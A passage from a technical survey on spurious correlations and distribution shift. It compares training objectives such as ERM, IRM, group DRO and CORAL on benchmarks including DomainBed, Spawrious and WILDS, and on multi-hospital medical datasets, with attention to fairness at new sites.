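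The network's architecture affects which biases it relies on. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that their convolutional networks relied very little on the digit's position, although it was one of the seven biases. The gap in accuracy between images with a typical and an unusual position was 2.2 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the method. When they added layers that let the network use position, the gap grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. The plain network is therefore already biased toward ignoring position, which helps when position is spurious and hurts when it determines the label.

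A fixed preference therefore determines which world has the smaller error but does not change the sum of the errors. The same is true of a weight penalty, early stopping or a network pretrained on other data, if the developer would use the same one in both worlds. The sum falls below 100% only if the developer knows something about the world and chooses accordingly. For example, a developer who knows whether position matters can include or leave out the position layers to match.

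Augmentation supplies this kind of knowledge more directly. Training on randomly recoloured digits teaches the network to ignore colour. In the comparison in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025), a method of this type reached 73.1% on Colored MNIST, the same as a network trained on grey images. On Lin and colleagues' second dataset, where colour determines the label, the same augmentation would destroy the stable feature.

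Surner and colleagues themselves supply the information through pairs of examples. Each pair has the same content and differs only in the spurious attribute, such as one bird pasted onto water and onto land. Each training step of their method, IPG, has two parts:

1. Update the network to bring its internal evidence for each class closer together within each pair, while keeping examples with different labels apart.
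2. Update it again on the ordinary training loss. If the network still classifies too many pairs inconsistently, this second update is limited to a fraction of the size of the first.

One test of IPG used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background. A second test reversed the task, so that the label names the background and the bird is the spurious feature. Because bird and background always match in training, both tasks have the same training labels, which makes them a real example of the two worlds.

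We can check the argument against the published results. If a predictor classifies 40% of the landbirds on water as "land", its accuracy on this group is 40% when the label depends on the bird and 60% when it depends on the background. Worst-group accuracy in each task is at most the accuracy on this group, so a single predictor's two worst-group accuracies add up to at most 100%. A larger sum requires information that differs between the tasks.

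| Method | Information that differs between the tasks | Worst group, label follows bird | Worst group, label follows background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 37.9% | 62.7% | 100.6% |
| EPG (best version) | Boxes around the relevant part of the image | 56.1% | 56.5% | 112.6% |
| GALS | Attention targets derived from language | 56.7% | 72.9% | 129.6% |
| IPG | 124 pairs of images | 86.3% | 86.7% | 173.0% |

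Ordinary training exceeds the limit by only 0.6 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The other methods exceed it by more, IPG by far the most. On the first task, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with only 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208.

IPG's lead over the other methods is less surprising given what a pair contains. An image of a waterbird on land, known to have the same label as the same bird on water, is a labelled counterexample. The pairs fill in the missing groups, so the combined data are no longer case (c). The other methods in the table had no such images, and we cannot tell from the comparison how well ordinary training or group DRO would have used them.

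Making good pairs can also be difficult. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a person's gender while keeping the hair colour. The edits left artefacts and often changed other features, since hairstyle and gender are linked. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but it varied by about 8 points between runs and remained below the 88.9% that group DRO achieved with annotated groups.

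Park and colleagues rely on labelled attributes instead of pairs. Their method, SCER, averages the network's representation of each group and computes two directions from the averages. The spurious direction is the difference between groups with the same label and different attributes, such as red and green images of the same class. The core direction is the difference between groups with the same attribute and different labels. Training then penalises a classifier for relying on the first and rewards it for relying on the second. In their theoretical model, the worst-group error under a typical spurious correlation is

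$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12 S-\tfrac12 C\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S and C measure how strongly the classifier uses the spurious and the core direction. With C = 2, reducing S from 1 to 0 lowers the error from 31% to 16%.

Another experiment removed one group from the Colored MNIST training set. Of the remaining training images, 50% had the first label and its usual colour, 40% had the second label and its usual colour, and 10% had the second label and the first label's colour. Worst-group accuracy, counting the missing group, was 9.7% for ERM, 44.1% for group DRO and 59.6% for SCER.

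This is a harder test than most, but not quite case (c), because one group of counterexamples remains. The second label appears in both colours, so SCER can estimate how colour affects the representation. The first label's colour appears with both labels, so SCER can also estimate the effect of the label. It can apply these estimates to the missing group if colour affects the representation of both classes in a similar way. That assumption and the colour labels are its outside information. If the last 10% were missing too, no label would appear in two colours and no colour with two labels, so SCER could not estimate either effect.

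## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and tested it on data with a known bias. Benchmarks compare many methods using the same datasets, networks and amount of tuning. In these comparisons, few methods have clearly beaten ordinary training (ERM), and researchers disagree about whether the problem is the methods or the benchmarks.

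### Holding out one environment

A domain generalisation benchmark uses datasets with several labelled environments. One such dataset, PACS, shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three of these environments and measure accuracy on the fourth. They repeat this until each environment has been the test set once, then average the results.

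Training also involves hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. Developers normally try several values and keep those that work best on validation data resembling the test data. In domain generalisation, they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of hyperparameters as part of the learning problem, and they consider an algorithm incomplete if it has no rule for making that choice. They compare three rules:

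- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Hide each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and keep the settings with the best average accuracy on the hidden ones. This assumes that training and test environments come from one common population of environments.
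- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the settings using labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods. They report it for reference and allow each algorithm only 20 tries.

Colored MNIST shows how much the rule for choosing settings matters. In its three environments, the colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Suppose the third environment is hidden, and the developer has to choose between settings that produce a network that uses the colour and settings that produce one that uses the digit.

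| What the network follows | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Only the third rule selects the digit. With a weak enough penalty, IRM is almost the same as ERM, so the first two rules favour settings that make the penalty ineffective.

Leave-one-domain-out validation can also go wrong when a different environment is hidden. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, a network trained on either one learns a colour rule that fails in the other, with an average accuracy of 15%. Settings so poor that the network only guesses would score 50%, so validation would select them instead.

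### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built these rules into DomainBed, a benchmark whose first release in 2020 covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets. For every algorithm and hidden environment, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows accuracy on hidden environments, averaged over all seven datasets and for Colored MNIST alone.

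| Selection rule | ERM, all | IRM, all | Group DRO, all | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Group DRO, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, no algorithm beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point under any model-selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made the comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and note that other methods might benefit from the same changes. The gains over ERM reported in earlier papers may therefore be partly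 due to ERM baselines that could have been trained better.

Most of the gap between IRM and ERM under training-domain validation comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 71.1% and ERM 71.3%. Most of Group DRO's shortfall against ERM also comes from DomainNet. Group DRO used the training environments as its groups in these tests. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of those groups, so it did not apply to the hidden environment.

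On Colored MNIST, a network would average about 52% if it scored 73% in two environments and 10% in the third, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. When one of the first two environments is held out, the training data include the reversed one. Colour then matches the label in at most half of the pooled data, so ERM should learn the digit instead. The failure comes from the case in which the reversed environment is held out. By the same arithmetic, IRM's 70.2% would mean about 65% in that case.

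IRM scored 18 points higher when its settings were chosen using test data, whereas ERM gained only 6.5 points. Some of IRM's 20 settings produced a network that mostly ignored the colour, so the objective can work. But training data alone did not identify those settings. A developer would need labelled examples of the reversal to find them, and could then add those examples to the training data. Comparing IRM's 70.2% with ERM's 52.0% would be misleading, because only IRM's score relied on information from the test environment.

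IRM did not generally outperform ERM under test-domain validation either. Without Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual protocol may leak information about the test data even under the stricter rules.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer methods do show gains on DomainBed, usually in papers by their developers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with several specialised parts, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes to a prediction. Each expert matches features only across the environments it mainly serves. On four DomainBed datasets, with training-domain validation, the method averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ERM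 with the same type of base network.

Their tests on PACS help to separate the causes of this gain.

| Training on PACS | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, standard network | 86.2% |
| ERM, network with experts | 89.1% |
| Experts, features matched across all environments | 87.1% |
| Experts, features matched selectively (full method) | 90.9% |

More than half of the improvement over standard ERM came from changing the network while still training it with ERM. Matching features across all environments, even separately for each label, lowered accuracy by two points. The full method beat ERM with experts by 1.8 points, but took about 12 times as long to train as a standard ResNet-50 with ERM.

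In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets that combine video, sound, text or other signals, training 7,402 networks. They gave each method its default settings and ten random trials, and chose among these by training-domain validation. For reference, they trained a model on data from the target environment. The table shows results with several training environments, using video and sound for the two action tasks.

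| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, a description that fits the sentiment task better than the motor task, where the gap was 8.3 points. But the third column gives the specialised methods an advantage because it shows the best one for each row, selected after the test. A developer would have to choose a method beforehand, and the best method varied by task. MBCD, the best on the kitchen videos, did slightly worse than ERM on the motors. MOOSA, which Dong helped to develop, was the best in the other three rows.

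The study included JAT, a form of the adversarial feature matching described earlier, but not IRM or group DRO. JAT beat ERM by 0.5 to 4.1 points in all ten combinations of task and signals with several training environments.

Delzer and Bender tested a different problem, in which every group appears in training but some are tiny. Eight of their nine tests used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The spurious features included a watermark, the colour cast of a hospital's microscope images and the gender of the person in a portrait. The ninth test used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles with a naturally occurring bias.

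The comparison applied five correction methods to a biased network trained by ERM. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label.

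The next table averages the accuracies of the four groups in each test, and then averages these over the nine tests.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Additional information |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | None |
| DFR | 68.8% | Group labels |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | Group labels |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | Group labels |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | Group labels |
| CFKD | 84.1% | A teacher trained on balanced data |

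Group DRO improved average group accuracy in all nine tests, by 0.3 to 17.3 points. It might have done better if it had been used to train the network from the start, as its designers intended. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images the network had already been trained on.

CFKD performed best in six tests, but Bender is one of its developers. CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, had learned from a dataset with groups of equal size, while the other methods had no access to such data. CFKD's lead therefore shows the value of a reliable expert at least as much as that of the training procedure.

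Model selection was a problem here too. If a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. On smiling portraits with a watermark, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool, although only 20% and 58% of the images the tool assigned to the two small groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mostly to the tiny validation groups.

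### When accuracy rises everywhere

ERM may do well on benchmarks because most of them do not penalize a model for using spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of their seven datasets, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Ye and colleagues observe that most research had concentrated on diversity shift, where new features appear, rather than on correlation shift.

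Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, test whether a benchmark rewards removing spurious features. They compare many models' accuracy on data like the training data with their accuracy in the new environment. If the two rise together, the benchmark shows "accuracy on the line". The model that is most accurate on data like the training data is then usually the best choice for the new environment too, and removing spurious features brings no reward.

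The cow example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model classifies a share w of the pictures by the background and the rest by the animal's shape. Its accuracy on the pooled training data is 0.75 + 0.10w. In a new country where a share r of the animals stand on their usual background, it is

$$0.75+(r-0.75)\,w$$

Relying more on the background raises accuracy in training, but it raises accuracy in the new country only if r is above 75%. If r is below 75%, it lowers accuracy there.

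| Share classified by background | Training data | New country, r = 80% | Unusual backgrounds in that country | New country, r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 0% | 10% |

A benchmark with the country in the third column would show accuracy on the line and rank the background rule first. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show accuracy on the line. The paper recommends looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

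Accuracy can also fall for the animals on unusual backgrounds even when it rises overall, as the fourth column of the table shows. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They found some, occasionally containing more than half of the test set. A search like this is likely to find a few such examples by chance, so the more convincing evidence is that the subsets were large and that their examples had recognisable content in common.

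These results weaken the case against invariance methods, but they are not evidence for them. If removing spurious features cannot raise a benchmark's score, the benchmark cannot show that IRM removes them. A developer who expects conditions like those in the third column should also prefer the background rule, at least if average accuracy is what matters. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen is concerned about critical uses where that expectation fails and developers may wrongly assume that ordinary training on very large datasets is enough.

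### Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a benchmark in which the background misleads the model in every test picture. They used a text-to-image model to generate 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and a captioning model to remove pictures without a visible dog.

Half of the tests use one-to-one correlations. In one of these, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training environment are in a desert and 3% are on a beach. In the second environment, the shares are 87% and 13%. The other breeds are split in the same proportions between the beach and a usual place that differs for each breed. In the test data, every breed appears in a place that was another breed's usual place in training.

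The other half use many-to-many correlations. In training, two breeds appear only in one pair of places and the other two only in another pair. In the test data, each pair of breeds appears in the other pair's places. The link between breeds and places holds without exception in both training environments, so reversing it falls under case (c), a change in something that stayed constant in training.

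All the methods were right on 98% to 99% of new pictures like those in training, but their accuracy on the test data varied widely. Lynch and colleagues chose settings by training-domain validation and used two sizes of network. The MMD-AAE method in the table matches feature distributions across environments, as CORAL does.

| Method | One-to-one, hard (larger network) | Many-to-many, hard (larger network) | All six tests, larger network | All six tests, smaller network |
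|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 63.5% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.7% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 71.9% |

A benchmark can show differences between the methods when the background is misleading, although their ranking depends partly on the network. CORAL beat ERM by more than seven points with both networks, while IRM was slightly better than ERM with one and slightly worse with the other. The comparison may be a little unfair to ERM, since Lynch and colleagues used ERM's results to classify the tests as easy, medium or hard.

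IRM's weak results on the one-to-one tests do not show that its principle fails, because the best prediction of breed from background is the same in both training environments. In both, a desert picture shows a bulldog, and a beach picture is equally likely to show any breed. The background therefore passes IRM's test for a stable feature. Only the frequency of the backgrounds changes, with beaches making up 3% of one environment and 13% of the other. CORAL penalises features whose distribution changes in this way.

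This cannot fully explain CORAL's lead. In the medium many-to-many test, every background is equally common in both training environments, yet with the larger network CORAL reached 65% and ERM 53%.

### Strength of the shift and label noise

The cow example also shows when we should expect an invariant predictor to beat ERM. Let a be the accuracy of the stable feature, p the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and r the same share in the new environment. If the two features err independently, the most accurate training rule follows the spurious feature only when p is greater than a. Following it costs accuracy only when r is less than a. The invariant predictor therefore has the higher accuracy only if

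$$r<a<p$$

In the original Colored MNIST, these values are 10%, 75% and 85%, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Under a milder shift, with r above 75%, ERM would rank first.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies how strongly colour correlates with the label in a similar task. The colour matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test, so a stronger correlation in training means a stronger reversal in the test. As p increased from 50% to 98%, ERM's training accuracy rose towards 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only the shape stayed near 85% throughout.

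Results also depend on whether the training data include an environment where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When the colour in that environment matched the label 70% of the time, accuracy in the worst environment was far below typical accuracy. When it matched only 20% of the time, the two were much closer for all the baseline methods. As with the similar versions described earlier, a high score on the 20% version is not evidence of extrapolation.

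Reducing the label noise in Colored MNIST from 25% to 10% raises a to 90%, which is above p, so the condition no longer holds. This fits Huh and Baidya's results, in which IRMv1, the usual penalty method, did better than ERM on the original labels but much worse on the cleaner ones.

The amount of data also has an effect. Zhou and colleagues used another version of Colored MNIST to compare ERM and IRM with a network trained on grey images.

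| Training images | ERM | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

The network trained on grey images could not have reached 93% if a quarter of the labels had been flipped at random, so this version must have much cleaner labels than the original. IRM's lead shrank from three points to one, and both leads are about as large as the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues expect methods that use groups or compare averages to do best when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Many of the differences between environments in DomainBed are subtler and involve more features, so they are harder for such methods to isolate.

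## Evidence from real deployment settings

Researchers deliberately added the biases in Colored MNIST and Spawrious. An ecologist who sets up a new camera, or a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere, needs to know whether the same training objectives help with differences that nobody designed. Researchers could study this by training on existing data from some sites and testing on data from others, or by recording results while people use the system in their daily work. To test a training objective the second way, a hospital would have to run two models that differ only in their objective and compare patient outcomes.

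The studies discussed here all use stored data, and some test on sites that also supplied training data.

### Stored records and live use

A recent project on antibiotics shows how stored records can differ from what a model would receive in use. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before the laboratory results arrive. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which antibiotics will work against an infection, using 7.5 million laboratory results from four American medical centres.

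Many of the records gave the day of an event but not the hour. In the Stanford data, 53.8% of the cultures initially appeared to come from patients who had received an antibiotic that same day. Doctors may have written some of these prescriptions in response to the infection, and a live system could not have known about those when the culture was ordered. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues therefore removed all same-day records, and the median time since a patient's last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days. Testing on a held-out hospital might not have exposed this problem, because its records could also include prescriptions written after the culture was ordered.

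Stored data also cannot show how doctors would respond to the predictions. The project's estimates of how many prescriptions could change assume that doctors always follow the model. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues call for prospective validation, a test on new patients as they arrive, before any clinical use.

### WILDS

The best-known collection of tests on held-out sites is WILDS, which Koh and colleagues presented in 2021. They chose its ten datasets with specialists in each field. For each dataset, they required that the shift clearly lower the performance of ordinary training (ERM), and that the training data contain several labelled environments from which a method could learn something about the shift. The WILDS results are now dated because they come from the image and text networks of that time.

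"WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" compares ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. The methods were tuned on a validation set with a shift similar to the one in the test set. For the wildlife data, for example, the validation set contained pictures from cameras used in neither training nor testing. This helps a developer more than validation data that come only from the training sites.

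The table shows six of the ten datasets. The wildlife score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The other scores are accuracies in per cent. The satellite image score is for the worst region, the review score is for the user at the 10th percentile, and the comment score is for the worst group.

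| Test data | ERM without the shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife pictures from new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Satellite images from later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews by new users | 53.8 to 71.9, see below | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
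| Online comments, all groups seen in training | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The scores in the reference column were measured in different ways. For cameras and hospitals, the reference is the score on new images from the training sites. For cells and satellite images, it is the score after Koh and colleagues added data from the test conditions to the training set. For comments, it is the average over the whole test set. The corresponding average for reviews is 71.9%, but the model did about equally badly for the worst-served users whether or not they were in the training data, so a like-for-like reference would be close to 53.8%.

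Group DRO did worse than ERM on nine of the ten datasets, and IRM did worse on eight of the nine where it was tested. The exception for both was the comments dataset. Some of these gaps are uncertain. On the tissue slides, scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, more than the difference between ERM and either method. On the wildlife pictures, the gaps of 16 and 7 points are well outside the variation between runs.

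### Why the comments were different

CivilComments, the toxicity dataset used earlier to test JTT, is an example of case (a). Its groups depend on whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. The test comments come from different articles, but every group also appears in the training data. Group DRO's guarantee therefore applies as long as each group's comments are similar in training and test. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points, but it remained 22 points below ERM's average accuracy.

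Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain of 10 points to upsampling rather than invariance. Their implementations of IRM and CORAL drew examples from the smaller groups more often than those groups occur in the data. This changes the group proportions directly, as the fixed weights discussed earlier do, and it would help even without an invariance penalty.

A new camera or hospital involves cases (b) and (c) as well. As in DomainBed, group DRO treated each training site as a group, so its guarantee did not apply to a new site. IRM had more environments to learn from, since the training set contained over 200 cameras, but a new camera may also have a background or lighting that none of the training cameras had.

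The tissue slides come closer to pure case (c). Half of the images show tumour and half show normal tissue, so recognising the hospital should not help the model predict the label, unlike in the pneumonia data from New York and the NIH. Earlier research suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how their laboratories stain the tissue. Equal label frequencies also remove one of the main objections to matching feature distributions, but CORAL still had the lowest average score, with large variation between runs.

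*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the spread of losses across test environments for the wildlife pictures and for a WILDS dataset of molecules. IRM and group DRO tended to have more environments with very high losses than the other methods, so there was little sign that these robust objectives sacrifice average performance to protect the worst new sites. The paper's own method, EQRM, which minimises a chosen quantile of the losses across training environments, tended to do better in the worst environments than ERM, IRM and group DRO.

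### Gaps that no reweighting can close

The satellite training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, but all regions appear in both. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed little between regions on earlier images but more on later ones. If a weakness in one region appears only in future images, group DRO has no high training loss to reduce, even when that region is a listed group.

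Other gaps are not caused by a shift. Koh and colleagues also used records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon to predict whether each person had one. They oppose the policing practice and used the data only to study biased records. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training a model specifically on the worst-off groups did not reduce the differences. The model did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops and so were well represented in the data. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

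WILDS leaves out this dataset for that reason. A developer can run the same check before choosing a robust objective. If a model trained on plenty of data from the affected group does no better on that group, reweighting the groups is unlikely to help.

### Intensive care and chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with seven other methods on two medical tasks. The first was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital from their first 48 hours in intensive care, with models trained on three regions of the United States and tested on the South. The second was to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, with models trained on two American datasets and tested on a Spanish one.

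On the unmodified intensive-care data, ERM had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.870 for IRM and 0.856 for group DRO. A model trained on Southern patients alone reached only 0.852. The shift to the South was evidently small, so this test could not show an advantage for any robust method. But methods with an adjustable invariance penalty tended to perform worse in the South as Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalty.

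On the Spanish X-rays, which were a real distribution shift, ERM scored 0.862 at recognising eight conditions at once, and a model trained on the Spanish data scored 0.894. IRM and group DRO scored slightly below ERM. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM scored 0.718, but ERM's score varied by 0.053 between repetitions. No method was consistently better across the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then made the intensive-care task harder by adding a copy of the correct answer to each patient's record and reversing the copy for some patients. In the hardest version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. This is case (b), with the same structure as Colored MNIST. In milder versions, the copy was wrong more often in training.

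They chose the settings in two ways, once using held-out patients from the training regions and once using a separate set of patients for whom the clue was wrong half the time. The table gives the AUC in the South. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Clue wrong in training, on average | Settings chosen on | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.347 |
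| 10% | Separate patients | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.733 |
| 30% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.704 |
| 30% | Separate patients | 0.697 | 0.724 | 0.748 |
| 50% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| 50% | Separate patients | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

Zhang and colleagues found significant gains over ERM only when the false correlation was extreme. Even then, the methods scored well below an ERM model that never received the falsely correlated clue (AUC about 0.87). In the hardest version, with settings chosen on the training regions, the best of the seven methods had an AUC of 0.400, which is worse than guessing.

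The choice of validation patients affected performance much more than the choice of objective. In the hardest version, it raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, while switching from ERM to IRM added at most about 0.05. But the larger gain required labelled data in which the shortcut no longer worked, as test-domain validation does in DomainBed.

More varied training data also helped. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added outcome-related noise to each patient's recorded weight. When they made the strength of the noise's relation to the outcome vary more between regions, ERM's AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 with no change to the objective.

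### Multi-site studies since 2025

More recent medical studies are similarly mixed. Londschien and colleagues found the small gains from anchor regression, described earlier, on held-out intensive-care databases, so their study is also a test on stored data. *DISCERN* (2026) reviews other intensive-care studies in which tests at the training hospitals overestimated performance elsewhere and models used hospital-specific features as shortcuts for predicting death. For sepsis, the best way to adapt a model depended on the hospital receiving it.

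The antibiotic project tested group DRO with the four medical centres as groups. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, its median AUC was 0.711, compared with 0.720 for ordinary training on the pooled data. Mass General Brigham had contributed training data, so this was not a test on an unseen hospital. The test was also unlikely to show a benefit, because the pooled model's median AUC ranged only from 0.691 (at Stanford) to 0.715 across the four centres, which left little difference between hospitals for group DRO to reduce.

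In a study by Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, the passage of time affected performance more than the choice of objective did. When they trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, instead of dividing patients at random, AUC fell by 0.04 on average, more than four times the difference between group DRO and pooling.

They also tested a simple correction that needs only one number from the new hospital, its local rate of resistance to the antibiotic. With p for a predicted probability of resistance and π for the overall rate, the correction is

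$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{local}})=\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{model}})-\mathrm{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}})+\mathrm{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}})$$

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of resistance, and the overall rate was 10% in training but is 30% at the new hospital. The corrected prediction is 49%. The formula assumes that resistant cases look the same everywhere, and so do susceptible ones. This is case (a) with the two labels as groups.

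Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues held out one centre at a time and corrected the model's predictions using that centre's actual resistance rate, which a hospital would have to estimate from past results. In the five comparisons where this rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.037. It does not change which patients the model ranks as most at risk, so it cannot repair a model that relies on the wrong features.

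### Fairness at a new site

A model can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital while becoming less fair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using six collections of chest X-rays. In most experiments, they trained models on images from Boston and tested them on the other five collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by comparing how often a model missed an illness in different groups of patients.

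At the training site, an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a miss rate that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training that removes age information from the features could each close this gap with a similar AUC. In some tasks, however, fairer models had less reliable probabilities for some groups.

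The improvement in fairness often did not carry over to new sites. For each of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, Yang and colleagues compared many models and measured how fairness in Boston correlated with fairness elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

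The gap between two groups' error rates at a new site equals the gap at the original site plus the difference between the changes in the two groups' rates. One model trained on images from Stanford missed illness about equally often in women and men, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. Group DRO can reduce the original gap because it is visible in the training data, but the rest depends on how the new site affects each group, which training data from one hospital do not show.

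Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model without data from the new site. Models whose features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race were fairer at new sites, on average, than models with the smallest fairness gap at the training site. Among the methods, adversarial removal of this information gave the best average fairness at new sites. Removing it is not always appropriate, because sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer, and a model that ignored it would lose useful information.

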